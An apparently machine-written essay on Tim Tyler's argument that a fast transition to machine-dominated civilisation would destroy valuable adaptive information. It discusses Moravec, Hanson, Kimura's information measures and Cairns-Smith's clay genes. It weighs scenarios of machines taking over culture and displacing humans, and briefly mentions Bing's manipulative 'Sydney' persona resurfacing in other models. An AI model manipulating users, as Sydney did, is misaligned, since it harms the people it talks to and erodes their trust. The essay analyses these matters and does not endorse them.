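# Would a Fast Transition to a Machine-Dominated Civilisation Lose Valuable Adaptive Information?

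## The argument that a fast transition to machines loses information

Humans inherit useful information through their parents' DNA and through the culture they learn from other people. Much of it is adaptive information, meaning that it exists because it helped something persist or succeed in its environment. Examples include the genes behind an immune response, a potter's grip on wet clay and a village's rules for sharing water. Machines now store and produce a growing part of human culture, and some writers expect them to eventually run most of civilisation. Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, thinks that such a change would probably destroy some of this information, and that a fast change would be likely to destroy more than a slow one.

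Tyler made the argument in two blog posts, *Large swarms of stupid minions* (22 November 2014) and *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015). In the first, he forecast what he called a "memetic takeover", in which culture carried by machines displaces life based on DNA. He classed it as a kind of genetic takeover, an idea he took from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, in which a new hereditary material arises within an older system and then replaces the old one. Tyler wrote that such events are likely to bring mass extinctions and "the loss of significant quantities of adaptive information". A rapid transition seemed undesirable to him because it raises the chance of losing or damaging things.

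He returned to the idea on 11 June 2015, when discussing endangered species. The present wave of extinctions is not yet a mass extinction by Tyler's definition, which requires the loss of 75% of species in a short time, but he thought a memetic takeover might cause one. Many creatures would probably survive in nature reserves or historical simulations, though he found it far from clear how many. He thought a slower takeover would mean fewer accidental losses.

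Neither post gives the argument more than a few sentences. Tyler did not explain how speed would cause the loss or estimate how much information would be lost. He said the loss would matter because extinctions destroy things of value, and he assumed that people would want to prevent that.

### Culture as a second system of inheritance

Researchers on cultural evolution mostly use a definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) quotes as typical of the field. They define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. Culture can evolve because natural selection can act on any material, provided that things vary, later things resemble earlier ones, and some variants do better than others. Tools meet these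 conditions because makers produce different types, new tools resemble old ones, and the types that suit local needs become more common. Darwin thought that words also undergo natural selection, and insisted that he meant this literally.

Tyler prefers to talk about memes. Richard Dawkins introduced the word in 1976 for units of culture that people copy, such as tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. He took memes to be replicators, things that make faithful copies of themselves as genes do, but most researchers in the field doubt that much of culture works like this. Someone who tastes a good sponge cake and then bakes a similar one has usually used a recipe she already knew, or worked one out from what she knows about baking, rather than copied the original. Ideas also tend to have several sources. A child may pick up a belief in God from a whole community, so nobody could trace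 it to a single parent belief.

None of this weakens the argument about lost information much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1998 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which people are bad at working out what others have in mind, but also have an exaggerated tendency to adopt whatever is most common around them. This tendency corrects many of the mistakes, so the next generation as a whole ends up with roughly the same spread of practices as the last. A population can therefore keep a useful practice even when no individual copies it very well. Tyler's argument requires only that culture stores useful information in some such way, and that something can interrupt its transmission.

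### Moravec's thesis

The idea that machines might take over culture comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He presented it in a paper, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos in September 1987. He developed it more fully in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

Moravec argued that genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, while humans also rely on a large and fast-growing body of information outside their genes, which they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still depends on living people, but every year machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending it. At some point, he argued, machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find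 itself out of a job". Moravec welcomed this, partly because he believed that little of value need be lost in the transition. He also pointed out that the existing arrangement is wasteful, because genes usually survive a person's death in children and relatives, while much of what the person learned does not.

Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, a talk about the same prospect, added a point that matters for the question of loss. New technologies often do not descend from the ones they displace. The fountain pen is partly a modified quill, but the typewriter owes very little to the pen, because its designers drew on other machines. A successor of that kind can win without ever taking in what its predecessor embodied. Tyler compared the present state of thinking to the horse and cart, half organic and half mechanical, with people and computers working together and the computers not yet able to go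 on alone. (Typewriters did not abolish pens, of course, and a takeover need not destroy everything it pushes aside.)

Some biologists have denied that culture could ever become independent of genes. Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". A later paper, *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, agreed, arguing that when culture is out of line with genetic fitness, selection favours minds that are choosier about what they learn, so culture can never become completely independent of genes. Tyler answered in another post that selection against an outcome does not necessarily prevent it. Selection acted against the extinction of the dodo, but the dodo still died out. Parasites can wipe out their hosts, as avian malaria and bird pox seem to have done to many Hawaiian birds in the late nineteenth century, and this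 becomes more likely when the parasite has other hosts to live on. Networked computers could be another host for culture, besides humans.

This seems to show that the leash could break, but not that it will. The relative speeds do support Tyler, because genes need generations to respond, and a leash that takes centuries to tighten would not restrain a change that takes decades. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood reviewed the evidence and concluded that culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution and is overtaking it as the main force in human evolution.

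Recent work also describes machines as participants in culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) treats a language model both as an instrument for measuring a culture and as a new actor that changes it. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a small example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile, manipulative persona known as Sydney. Users tried to bring it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles probably became training material for later models. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. Sahoo overstates the case by presenting this as a strain of culture that spread through machine training and not through people, since people elicited the persona and wrote about it. Tyler's horse and cart describes what happened better.

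### What machine domination could look like

In a machine-dominated civilisation, machines do most of the work, make most of the decisions, and create and pass on most of the culture. This definition leaves open whether humans survive, and writers on the subject have imagined very different outcomes.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described a future in which humans enjoy a long and comfortable retirement while robots run the industries. Governments tax the automated companies and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. People keep the sole right to vote, and the laws that bind the companies are built into their software. Because a company survives only if it pleases human customers, human taste continues to steer how machines develop. Human DNA is safe under this mild form of machine domination, but the know-how of the people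 who used to run the farms and factories is less safe, since nobody needs it to earn a living any more.

Sahoo is concerned with a less visible change, in which people carry on much as before, but AI systems make most of the stories and images, decide who sees which ones, and take the place of friends, teachers and therapists. Sahoo calls it "memetic capture" when cultural evolution no longer serves mainly human ends and people can no longer recognise this. This can happen without anyone losing a job or a vote. People could gradually lose the norms and tastes they used to work out with one another.

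Tyler expected a harsher outcome. In *The Engineered Future* he argued that designed organisms will outcompete evolved ones, because engineers can use mutation and selection, as nature does, but can also plan ahead, test designs in simulation and combine parts from unrelated species. He thought most existing organisms would disappear. He expected people to be kept in nature reserves, but wrote on his blog that a reserve for ten billion humans might face "significant budget scrutiny". In that scenario the genes themselves are at risk, along with everything that only living humans know how to do.

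### The five premises

Tyler never set his argument out in steps. To reach a conclusion about pace, it needs these:

1. Machines will take over the carrying and developing of culture.
2. The outgoing carriers, such as DNA, brains and human institutions, hold valuable adaptive information.
3. Some of that information will not reach the machines by default.
4. A faster transition loses a larger share of it.
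5. People can choose the pace, or something that does the same work as a slower pace, at acceptable cost.

If all five hold, people have a reason to prefer a slower transition or to pay for the substitute, though a large enough benefit from a fast transition could outweigh that reason.

To take over culture, machines must be able to keep themselves running, build their successors and add to what they inherit, and people must let them or fail to stop them. The machines do not have to be conscious, and humans do not have to die out. The argument does not depend on when this happens, so an error of a century in Moravec's timetable would not affect it.

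The fact that genes and customs contain information is not enough to show that the information is valuable. A custom can be well adapted to a world that no longer exists, and a gene can spread at the expense of the body that carries it. To be valuable, the information has to be useful to the next civilisation, or somebody has to care about it for its own sake. These standards pick out different things, since a machine economy might have no use for a lullaby that many people would be sorry to lose.

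Information fails to cross "by default" if machines do not take it in during their ordinary construction and use. The economist Robin Hanson, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), argued that future human-level AIs are literally our descendants, and that fearing them for their strangeness is an evolutionary mistake. Tyler (2024), in *Are AIs really our descendants?*, replied that this conflates separate lines of inheritance. In his view, machines will probably inherit from human culture, but not from human DNA unless people go to considerable effort to preserve the information in it. Tyler is right that the word "descendants" obscures the question, because machines could inherit from one line and not the other. His example does not settle how much of culture would cross, though, and most of the difficulty lies there. Any loss would also be temporary if machines could easily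 rediscover what they failed to inherit.

The claim about speed compares two transitions that end in the same place but take different amounts of time. It holds only if saving information depends on a slow process that faster machines do not speed up as much as they speed up the transition. Suppose people can record and check a fixed number of practices each year during the overlap, when old and new carriers both work. Halving the overlap then halves the number they save. But if the advances that halve the overlap also double the number they can record and check each year, they save as many as before. Tyler's phrase about things getting lost "by accident" suggests that he had slow processes in mind, perhaps noticing that something is missing, but he did not name one.

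Tyler himself doubted that people can choose the pace. He thought technological progress follows a largely determined course, so people probably cannot do much to slow the machines, and he advised speeding up humans instead. The premise allows for this by including substitutes for a slower pace, such as a programme to record endangered skills before their last practitioners die. Delay also postpones whatever good the machines would do, so someone who expects them to cure diseases will want each year of waiting to save a lot of information.

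The argument can therefore fail in part. If some information would be lost, but a fast transition would lose no more of it than a slow one, the sensible response is to build better archives, because delay would achieve nothing. If the information would be lost and nobody can change the pace of the transition or find a substitute for the information, Tyler's argument is a forecast that doesn't support any advice.

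### How this differs from the fear of hostile machines

Tyler's argument doesn't require machines that kill people or pursue goals people would reject, which are the usual worries about advanced AI. In the retirement Moravec describes, robots obey the law and look after everyone, but a craft could still vanish if its last practitioners stopped teaching it and no robot had learned it. Conversely, hostile machines might scan every genome, library and brain before getting rid of people, and that catastrophe would lose little information. Someone could therefore accept or reject Tyler's argument whatever they think of the machines' goals.

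In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler credited cultural evolution with all of humanity's recent scientific, technological and moral progress and said that the future belongs to memes. He was fairly calm about that future, but he worried about what the transition might damage.

Sahoo also thinks speed is dangerous, because AI systems produce and test new cultural variants faster than societies can develop defences against the harmful ones. But Sahoo is concerned with the harm these new variants do, whereas Tyler is concerned with what would be lost. To address the harm, Sahoo proposes an index of how much cultural production, selection and participation remains in human hands, and citizens' assemblies with authority over the deployment of AI. The index tracks diversity, which has some bearing on loss, but it would not show whether a particular body of know-how had survived.

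### How little has been written on it

Hardly anything has been written on the argument itself apart from Tyler's posts. In 2013 Tyler complained that academic students of cultural evolution had entirely overlooked the machine takeover. He blamed their interest in prehistory and their habit of locating cultural evolution in individual people, which leaves little room for machines except as tools. Work by Sahoo and by Guilbeault and colleagues has since made that complaint out of date, but it deals with human agency and the prediction of cultural change. Susan Blackmore's *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* comes somewhat closer. She describes the arrival of memes as a dangerous event that transformed human bodies and the whole biosphere, and asks whether another such transition could follow, but this concerns the danger from a new replicator rather than the loss of what the old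 carriers knew.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from chemists interested in the origin of life, anthropologists who followed the decline of a craft, and engineers trying to rebuild a product after the original team had gone. They did not set out to test Tyler's claim, so applying each case to a civilisation of machines requires a further argument.

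## What adaptive information is and when it is valuable

Information is adaptive if it has already helped something persist or succeed. A gene for drought resistance qualifies if plants that carried it in dry places left more offspring, and a rule for sharing water qualifies if villagers kept it because it prevented shortages. A pattern that arose by accident and never helped anything does not qualify, however intricate it is.

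### Information, data and knowledge

Engineers mostly use "information" in the sense Claude Shannon gave it in 1948. Shannon measured how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so any statistical association counts. Artiga (2024), in *Biological Information*, explains why biologists usually want something narrower. A vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about a snake, and the call is wrong if there is no snake. In Shannon's sense, the snake carries just as much information about the call, and neither can be wrong. Shannon's measure also doesn't reflect whether the association does any good. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, point out that it could be just as high if each environment contained the organisms least fit for it.

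Adaptive information also differs from stored data. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible letters, so it can hold at most six billion bits. But much of the sequence is partly random, and a random letter takes up as much storage as a useful one. One remedy is to count only the letters where a change would do harm. These make up at least 7% of the human genome, which Peck and Waxman convert into 49 megabytes, or about 80 English books.

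They then show why the count is unreliable, using a standard mathematical model of evolution. They imagine a bacterium whose DNA starts as five million random letters, and assume that the effect of each letter depends on every other letter. Selection can improve this organism only about 17 times before any further single change would make it worse. Every letter now looks essential, and the count gives ten million bits, but selection has changed almost none of the sequence. Letters in real genomes are less interdependent than this, but the example is still a useful warning about institutions, where rules also depend on one another. If every small reform of a legal system makes things worse, that may only mean that its parts have come to rely on each other, and much of the arrangement could still be an accident.

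Adaptive information also differs from knowledge in the philosophical sense, which on most accounts requires at least a true belief and a good reason for holding it. A frog that snaps at small black spots needs neither. The habit spread because the spots were often flies, and it still works although some are not. People can likewise follow a useful practice for a bad reason or for none (a later section discusses this as causal opacity). A machine could therefore learn every true sentence in a library and still lack some of what the library's readers knew how to do. Conversely, much knowledge, such as the number of tiles on a particular roof, is not adaptive.

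### Kimura's measure

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early attempt to measure the information that selection builds up in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961). In his measure, a genetic make-up contains more information the less likely it is to arise by chance. If a better version of a gene starts at frequency *p* and spreads until everyone has it, the gain is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A version that starts at a frequency of 1/2 adds one bit, and each halving of the starting frequency adds another, so a version that starts at 1/1024 adds ten bits.

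Kimura could turn this into a rate because J. B. S. Haldane had already worked out how many deaths selection needs to replace one version of a gene with another. The total hardly depends on the strength of selection, since stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. In the simplest model, the better version has an advantage *s* and stands at frequency *x*, so the population's average fitness falls short of the best by *s*(1 − *x*). If the better version starts at frequency *p*, this shortfall adds up to ln(1/*p*) over the whole replacement, whatever the value of *s*. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts, Kimura noticed that Haldane's total is the same quantity as the information gained, and dividing it by ln 2 gives that information in bits.

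In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, Kimura (1960) estimated a substitution load of 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits, or one bit every three or four generations. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, he estimated a total of the order of 10⁸ bits. That is about 12 megabytes, less than 2% of what the human genome could store. He took this to represent everything that separates higher animals from their Cambrian ancestors. Kimura noted that his figure fell within the physicist Walter Elsasser's range of 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits for the information content of the human organism.

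These numbers are less reliable than they look. The 0.199 figure rests on Kimura's hypothesis that mutation rates evolve to minimise the total burden on a population, and on Haldane's guess of one gene replacement every 300 generations. Later theorists disagreed about the speed limit. David MacKay read Kimura as allowing at most one bit per generation and argued that sexual species can do much better. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Worden defended a limit close to Kimura's and called MacKay's assumptions absurd, but accepted that both results depend on the choice of model.

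The most general treatment so far is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the genomes that evolution would produce with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. Kimura's limit is too strict because he left out chance. When selection is weak and spread over many genes, it only slightly shifts the odds at each one, and the population gains far more information from the same total amount of selection. Under favourable assumptions, a population of 10,000 could gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this ever happened, and say more work is needed before anyone can say how much information a real organism's genome contains.

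Peck and Waxman have a more basic objection. If a gene has only two possible versions, knowing which one an organism carries provides at most one bit, yet Kimura's formula can give ten bits if the winning version started out rare. They propose log₂(Ω/*Q*) instead, where Ω is the number of possible types and *Q* is the number at least as fit as the one in question. Their exact measure is more complicated but never differs from this by more than four bits. With 1,024 possible types and a single best one, the formula also gives about ten bits for the best type.

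Both measures are reasonable, since Kimura counted how far selection had moved the population, while Peck and Waxman count how much an organism reveals about its surroundings. Peck and Waxman's measure is more helpful for someone worried about loss. If a useful variant disappears, people can recover it with a single test if they know it was one of two candidates, but they have to search if they know only that it was one of a thousand.

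### Why culture has no such figure

In principle, these ideas apply beyond DNA. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes a law, proposed by Wong and colleagues, that "functional information" increases in any system whose configurations undergo selection for a function. Jack Szostak introduced the term for biological molecules. It means much the same as Peck and Waxman's formula, in that the rarer the arrangements that do a job well enough, the more information each of them holds.

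The inputs for these calculations are hard to obtain for culture. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) explains that a rigorous calculation requires a list of every possible configuration and how well each one performs. Biologists can at least list the possible sequences for a short stretch of DNA, but nobody can list all possible marriage customs. Kimura's method also requires a starting frequency, and Hledík and colleagues' method requires an account of what would have happened without selection. A potter has usually thought about a new glaze before trying it, so it is not obvious how likely that glaze was "by chance".

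Even when the list is simple, the answer can depend on the units. Peck and Waxman imagine a species whose best mating call is 20 decibels, on a scale from 0 to 120, and a male that calls at 19.9. His call holds about 9 bits if loudness is measured in decibels, but nearly 38 if it is measured in watts per square metre. They think they have found a way to choose the right scale for traits that vary along one dimension, but nobody has extended it to more dimensions, and most customs vary along many.

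Nobody can measure a village's farming lore in megabytes, or show that a transition has lost 30% of a culture's adaptive information. Comparisons have to use things people can count, such as techniques, remedies or speakers of a language. Bits would also be a poor guide to value, because two genes can each add ten bits even if one protects against malaria and the other only slightly improves the sense of smell.

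The amount of adaptive information can also fall when circumstances change, even if nothing is erased. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) gives the example of a protein that HIV needs to multiply. When patients start taking drugs that block the protein, its functional information drops, then rises again as the virus evolves resistance. A machine economy could similarly make human skills less useful. When computers took over typesetting, experienced typesetters kept their knowledge, but much less of it was useful.

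### Adaptive for whom?

Adaptive information has to be adaptive for something. The layout of a casino may have survived because it keeps people gambling, which is good for the firm and bad for many of its customers. Genes, people, groups, firms and memes can all persist or fail to persist, so the same information can help one and harm another. For groups, it can be hard to say what success means. Peck and Waxman note that a group's fitness depends on which earlier groups count as its parents, and there are many ways to decide that. The decision is fairly easy for a beehive but harder for a company that has merged twice.

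Tyler thinks that genes and memes are now in open conflict over human fertility. *Are AIs really our descendants?* argues that they compete for people's limited time and energy, because what people spend on learning and spreading culture they can't spend on children. In small communities, people got much of their culture from their families, so a habit that prevented people from having families also left fewer children to learn it. Most culture now comes from strangers, so a habit can spread widely even if the people who have it have few children. Tyler believes that this explains most of the fall in birth rates, which Hanson blames on cultural drift. The mechanism is coherent, but Tyler offers little evidence for such a large claim. His account also ignores what people want, and many want small families. A norm of having two children might spread widely and satisfy the people who follow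 it, even though they pass on fewer of their genes.

The same confusion runs through the argument over whether AIs are our descendants. Hanson's essay in Quillette defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. On that definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now building machines that express human things like laughter, law and friendship, and these machines will pass them on to the machines they build. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* Hanson insists that he means the word literally. He argues that in a general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it brings about and that tend to do the same in turn. He accepts the odd consequence that a kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles along has descendants, as does a novel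 that other writers imitate. Pebbles make poor descendants because they inherit few features and soon stop rolling, whereas AIs inherit a lot and could continue indefinitely.

Tyler replies that a human being is more like a menagerie of many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. He says that, by Hanson's reasoning, the gut bacteria a person excretes would also be descendants. Tyler sees human resistance to AI as one lineage objecting to competition from another, rather than as the evolutionary mistake Hanson considers it to be.

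Hanson answers the bacteria example by saying that bacteria inherit very little from their host. But that makes descent a matter of degree, which depends on how much the heir receives. He says that AIs are now inheriting nearly everything about human culture that they are capable of inheriting, but the same could be true of something that can inherit very little. He also expects that capacity to keep growing, and says that AIs will inherit human behaviours and often even have similar bodies. How far the capacity will grow is in dispute. A commenter on his post objected that even if the word "descendant" fits AIs, it gives nobody a reason to care about them as they care about their children. That seems right, and it counts against Tyler's side as well. People have no obligation to want what natural selection favours, and a strand of DNA is not harmed by dying out. Genes, firms and memes can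 have adaptations, but a loss matters only if it matters to someone, whether that is a person, an animal or perhaps a future machine with interests of its own.

### Useful now, useful later, valued for itself

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a test for whether information is useful now: scramble the match between a thing and its surroundings, and see what changes. Moving rocks from one field to another would not change how many crumble within a year, but if birds that remember where they hid their food were moved to random parts of the forest, more of them would starve. The drop in survival is the value of the birds' information. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if it sensed nothing.

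We can imagine the same experiment for culture. Suppose two villages in different valleys swap their rules for sharing water. If both harvests fail, each set of rules held information about its own valley. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore history, so this test can disagree with the definition of adaptive information. That is an advantage here, because a history of success is good evidence that something works, but the test checks whether it still does. Most people want more from life than survival, so a version for civilisations would also have to count health, freedom and whatever else they care about.

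Information that does nothing today may be useful in conditions nobody has met yet, which economists would call option value. Genetics has clear examples. *Substitution load revisited* notes that Haldane had in mind populations that already contain variants which become helpful only when the environment changes, and that the speed of adaptation then depends mainly on how common those variants are. Kimura's formula shows how much this saves. Spreading a variant from a frequency of 1/1024 takes ten bits' worth of selection. A new mutation that begins as a single copy among a million takes twenty, and the population first has to wait for it to occur. *A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene* makes a similar point on the largest scale, crediting the renewal of life after every mass extinction to evolutionary potential that earlier life already contained. (Those recoveries took millions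 of years, so they are limited comfort.)

Option value also makes it hard to say whether a new civilisation is better adapted than an old one. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Francis Heylighen's example of one system that can survive situations A, B and C and another that can survive C, D and E. Neither is fitter overall, but a system that can survive all five is fitter than both. Machines that run power grids very well but have lost the ability to farm without electricity would be like the second system.

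The option to use information later doesn't justify keeping everything. Its value is roughly the chance that someone will need the information, multiplied by the loss from doing without it or the effort of working it out again, minus the resources needed to keep it. For most old bus timetables, that value is negative.

People also value some things for themselves. Someone may want a style of singing to continue without thinking it will ever solve a problem. This kind of value has no particular connection with adaptation, since people can treasure a song even if it was never selected for anything.

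### Four hard cases

The genome of the smallpox virus is full of information that was adaptive for the virus. In the wild, that information had negative value for humans, because the virus killed people in enormous numbers until vaccination wiped out the disease in the 1970s. But Peck and Waxman show that an organism adapted to an environment also carries information about that environment. Smallpox was adapted to the human body, so its genes for evading the immune system are a source of information about human immunity, and researchers have used the sequence in work on drugs and vaccines. This is a reason to keep some knowledge of the virus, under guard, but not to regret its extinction.

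Making gunflints was a skilled trade until percussion caps replaced flintlocks in the nineteenth century. The skill still counts as adaptive information because it developed through generations of practice in splitting flint to a useful shape. It has almost no military value now and is unlikely to regain any. But option value is often small and found in unexpected places. In this case, archaeologists learned from flint workers how ancient people could have made stone tools, a use no gunsmith would have predicted.

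Duelling spread among European gentlemen although it killed some of them. A man who refused a challenge could lose his standing, so the norm persisted even where most of those who followed it would have been better off without it. If everyone had somehow forgotten the custom, more of them would have lived. Its disappearance was a gain, and historians can still study it from documents. It is harder to tell whether an apparently harmful norm does some good that nobody has noticed. Defenders of duelling said that it kept gentlemen polite, and historians could settle that claim by looking at what happened to manners after duelling stopped.

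A dying language's names for local plants, and its distinctions between edible and poisonous ones, may hold adaptive information that nobody has written down anywhere else. Its words may also have been selected for being easy to say and remember, but that is adaptation to human mouths and memories, and other languages already have words that are easy to say and remember. Many of its sounds and irregular verbs probably have no adaptive explanation. A good botanical dictionary would therefore save most of the language's valuable adaptive information. Few of its last speakers would agree that this was most of what was worth saving, and they would be right that something else was being lost.

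### Which losses should count

In judging whether the outgoing carriers hold valuable adaptive information, we should therefore count a loss only if somebody would be worse off for it, either now or in conditions that have a reasonable chance of arising. By this test, losing gunflint making counts a little and losing the plant names counts more, but losing duelling or smallpox in the wild does not count. Things that people value for their own sake should be considered separately, because many of them are not adaptive and preserving them can require something different. A detailed recording might save all the practical use of a craft, for example, but the people who love it want somebody to go on practising it.

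The claim also depends on who survives the transition. If humans do, the information in their immune genes is valuable, but it need not be passed to machines as long as people still carry it. If only machines remain, they will have no infections for those genes to fight, and the genes might interest them mainly as chemistry. Some human institutions could keep their value in either case. Rules that stop partners from cheating one another, or that let strangers trade, solve problems that machines would also face if they had to cooperate. People developed many of those rules through long trial and error.

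## What survives when one carrier of information replaces another

Tyler expects a machine takeover to destroy information because he thinks takeovers in general do. When a new carrier replaces an old one, a piece of information can be transferred, rediscovered or dropped. Suppose a bakery replaces its baker with an automatic oven. The engineers transfer the baker's recipe by typing it in. They rediscover the best temperature by running tests, although the baker could have told them. The baker also used less water on damp days, but this information is dropped because nobody asked about it and the tests took place in dry weather.

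Rediscovery takes time and effort, but the successor ends up with the information, whereas dropped information is lost unless someone happens to find it again. A person who saw only the finished oven could not tell which settings came from the baker and which from the tests, and would have no reason to suspect that a trick for damp days was missing. Biologists who study the origin of life are in the same position, because they can examine modern cells but not whatever came before them.

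### Cairns-Smith's genetic takeover

The idea of a genetic takeover began as an answer to a problem in chemistry. DNA and RNA are chains of units called nucleotides, which cells make in many steps. Cairns-Smith, in *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life* (1985), argued that the early Earth could not have made nucleotides unaided. He counted 14 major hurdles and guessed that each would take about ten operations, such as mixing or heating, in the right order. If each of these 140 operations had a one in six chance of going right, making a batch should take about 10¹⁰⁹ attempts.

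But a player who can keep each six and move on to the next needs only about six throws of the die per step. At one throw a second, the whole game takes about a quarter of an hour. Organisms can build on past successes in this way because they pass on what worked. Cairns-Smith concluded that evolution was under way before there were any nucleotides, and that the first genes must therefore have been made of something else.

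His numbers are guesses, and chemists have since made certain nucleotides without help from living things, as Goldman and Kacar note in *Cofactors are Remnants of Life’s Origin and Early Evolution* (2021). The dice are still a good guide to when rediscovery is easy. A successor that can test each step separately will soon recover a long procedure it did not inherit, but it will probably never find one that doesn't work at all until every step is in place.

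Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were tiny crystals of clay. Clay minerals grow from water in layers, and he thought that irregularities in a crystal could repeat as it grew. When the crystal broke, each piece would carry the pattern and keep growing. He imagined two kinds of crystal in the pores of a sandstone. One clogs the pores and cuts off its own supply of dissolved minerals. The other has a spindly shape that lets water through, so it keeps growing, and fragments of it wash into other rocks. This would be natural selection without DNA.

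Some of these clay organisms then start using sunlight to make small organic molecules from carbon dioxide. The molecules spread because they help the clay. Oxalic acid, for example, keeps aluminium dissolved, and many clays need aluminium to grow. Over many generations, selection builds up longer and longer manufacturing sequences, and eventually some clays produce chains that resemble RNA. At first these chains serve only as building material, and Cairns-Smith thought their ability to copy themselves was an accident.

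Once the organic chains can copy themselves, the organism has two sets of genes. The order of units in a chain affects how it folds, so selection can now improve the chains as well as the clay. The chains begin to help join amino acids together, and eventually control protein production. Proteins and new kinds of membrane then replace the clay apparatus. Cairns-Smith thought organic machinery won because its atoms hold together more firmly, which allows it to be much smaller than machinery built from crystals that may dissolve. Eventually the organism no longer needs clay, and the clay genes disappear.

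He compared this to a rope that is hemp at one end and sisal at the other. No fibre runs the whole length, but the rope holds together because the sisal begins before the hemp ends. The theory depends on a similar overlap. His own summary of the theory, which the web page *Genetic Takeover* reproduces, includes a stage when organisms had both mineral and organic genes.

The overlap doesn't guarantee that information passes from the old carrier to the new one. Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* explains that the clay's information lies in defects that new layers copy as the crystal grows. Nothing in the organism translates those defects into a nucleotide sequence. The Origin of Life's *Genetic Takeover* accepts this, and compares the clay to a booster rocket that lifts a spacecraft and then falls away. But it argues that a lot of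 information could still cross indirectly, because the new parts replace the old ones roughly one at a time, and each has to do more or less the job of the part it replaces.

Suppose a layer of clay had kept the organism from drying out. Any organic layer that replaced it would have to do the same, or the organism would die. The organism would therefore keep the information about what the layer had to do but lose the information about how to do it with clay. That loss would be minor by the previous section's standard of value, since an organism without clay has no use for instructions on shaping it. But the function is sure to be preserved only when the successor takes over part by part inside a working system. The typewriter developed separately from the pen, so nothing forced its designers to keep whatever the pen did well.

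### How the clay hypothesis stands today

Few scientists accept Cairns-Smith's account. The review *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* concludes that he worked out each step in detail but later experiments have not supported the scenario. One set of published results seemed to support it, but nobody could replicate them.

Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, tested whether defects running through a crystal could store information like the holes in a punch card. They used potassium hydrogen phthalate, which forms crystals suited to a clear test. They split "mother" crystals, let the pieces go on growing in a solution with a glowing dye that marked the defects, and compared the patterns. The daughters reproduced their mothers' defects but added so many new ones that the crystals would have made very unreliable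 genes. Clay, which they did not test, might do better.

A later experiment was more encouraging. Caltech's *Researchers Demonstrate Possible Primitive Mechanism of Chemical Info Self-Replication* describes how Rebecca Schulman, Erik Winfree and a colleague built crystals from small DNA tiles, each crystal carrying a sequence of 0s and 1s. The crystals grew, mechanical force broke them, and the pieces kept copying the sequence without any enzymes. Winfree said that Cairns-Smith's principles were sound, although the team had not demonstrated the whole theory. The crystals only copied the sequence from layer to layer, which is not enough to start Darwinian evolution. The tiles were also made of DNA, whose origin the theory is supposed to explain.

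Current research supports clay more strongly as a helper in the origin of life than as an early genetic material. Kloprogge and Hartman's review *Clays and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes experiments in which the clay montmorillonite helped chemically primed nucleotides join into RNA chains of up to about 50 units. *The role of minerals in prebiotic evolution* (2026) similarly suggests that minerals concentrated the ingredients of life, sped up reactions and provided shelter. If clay did only this, there were no clay genes for a later genetic material to replace.

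This is awkward for Tyler, who took the idea from Cairns-Smith. Tyler thinks early life probably passed through several genetic materials, starting with clays and ending with RNA and then DNA. The Origin of Life's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* quotes a 1976 remark by Dawkins that if the first replicators were unlike DNA, they "were utterly destroyed", since no trace of them remains. But there would also be no trace of clay genes if they had never existed, so their absence from modern cells can't show that a takeover destroyed anything. The Origin of Life's *Enumerating genetic gakeovers* [sic] treats at least one takeover as fairly certain but leaves the total number open, which is a very small sample for working out what takeovers usually do.

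### What RNA left behind

There is better evidence for a later change. According to the RNA world hypothesis, RNA once both stored genetic information and did the chemical work that proteins now do, until DNA took over the storage and proteins took over most of the work. Goldman and Kacar describe this hypothesis as one of the most widely accepted accounts of how the genetic system began.

Moving genetic storage from RNA to DNA was probably easier than moving chemical work from RNA to proteins. Each letter of RNA has a counterpart in DNA, so an enzyme can copy a sequence from one to the other, as one of HIV's enzymes does when the virus infects a cell. But an RNA enzyme works because of its shape, and no known process can use that shape to make a protein that does the same job, so proteins had to evolve their own ways of doing each one.

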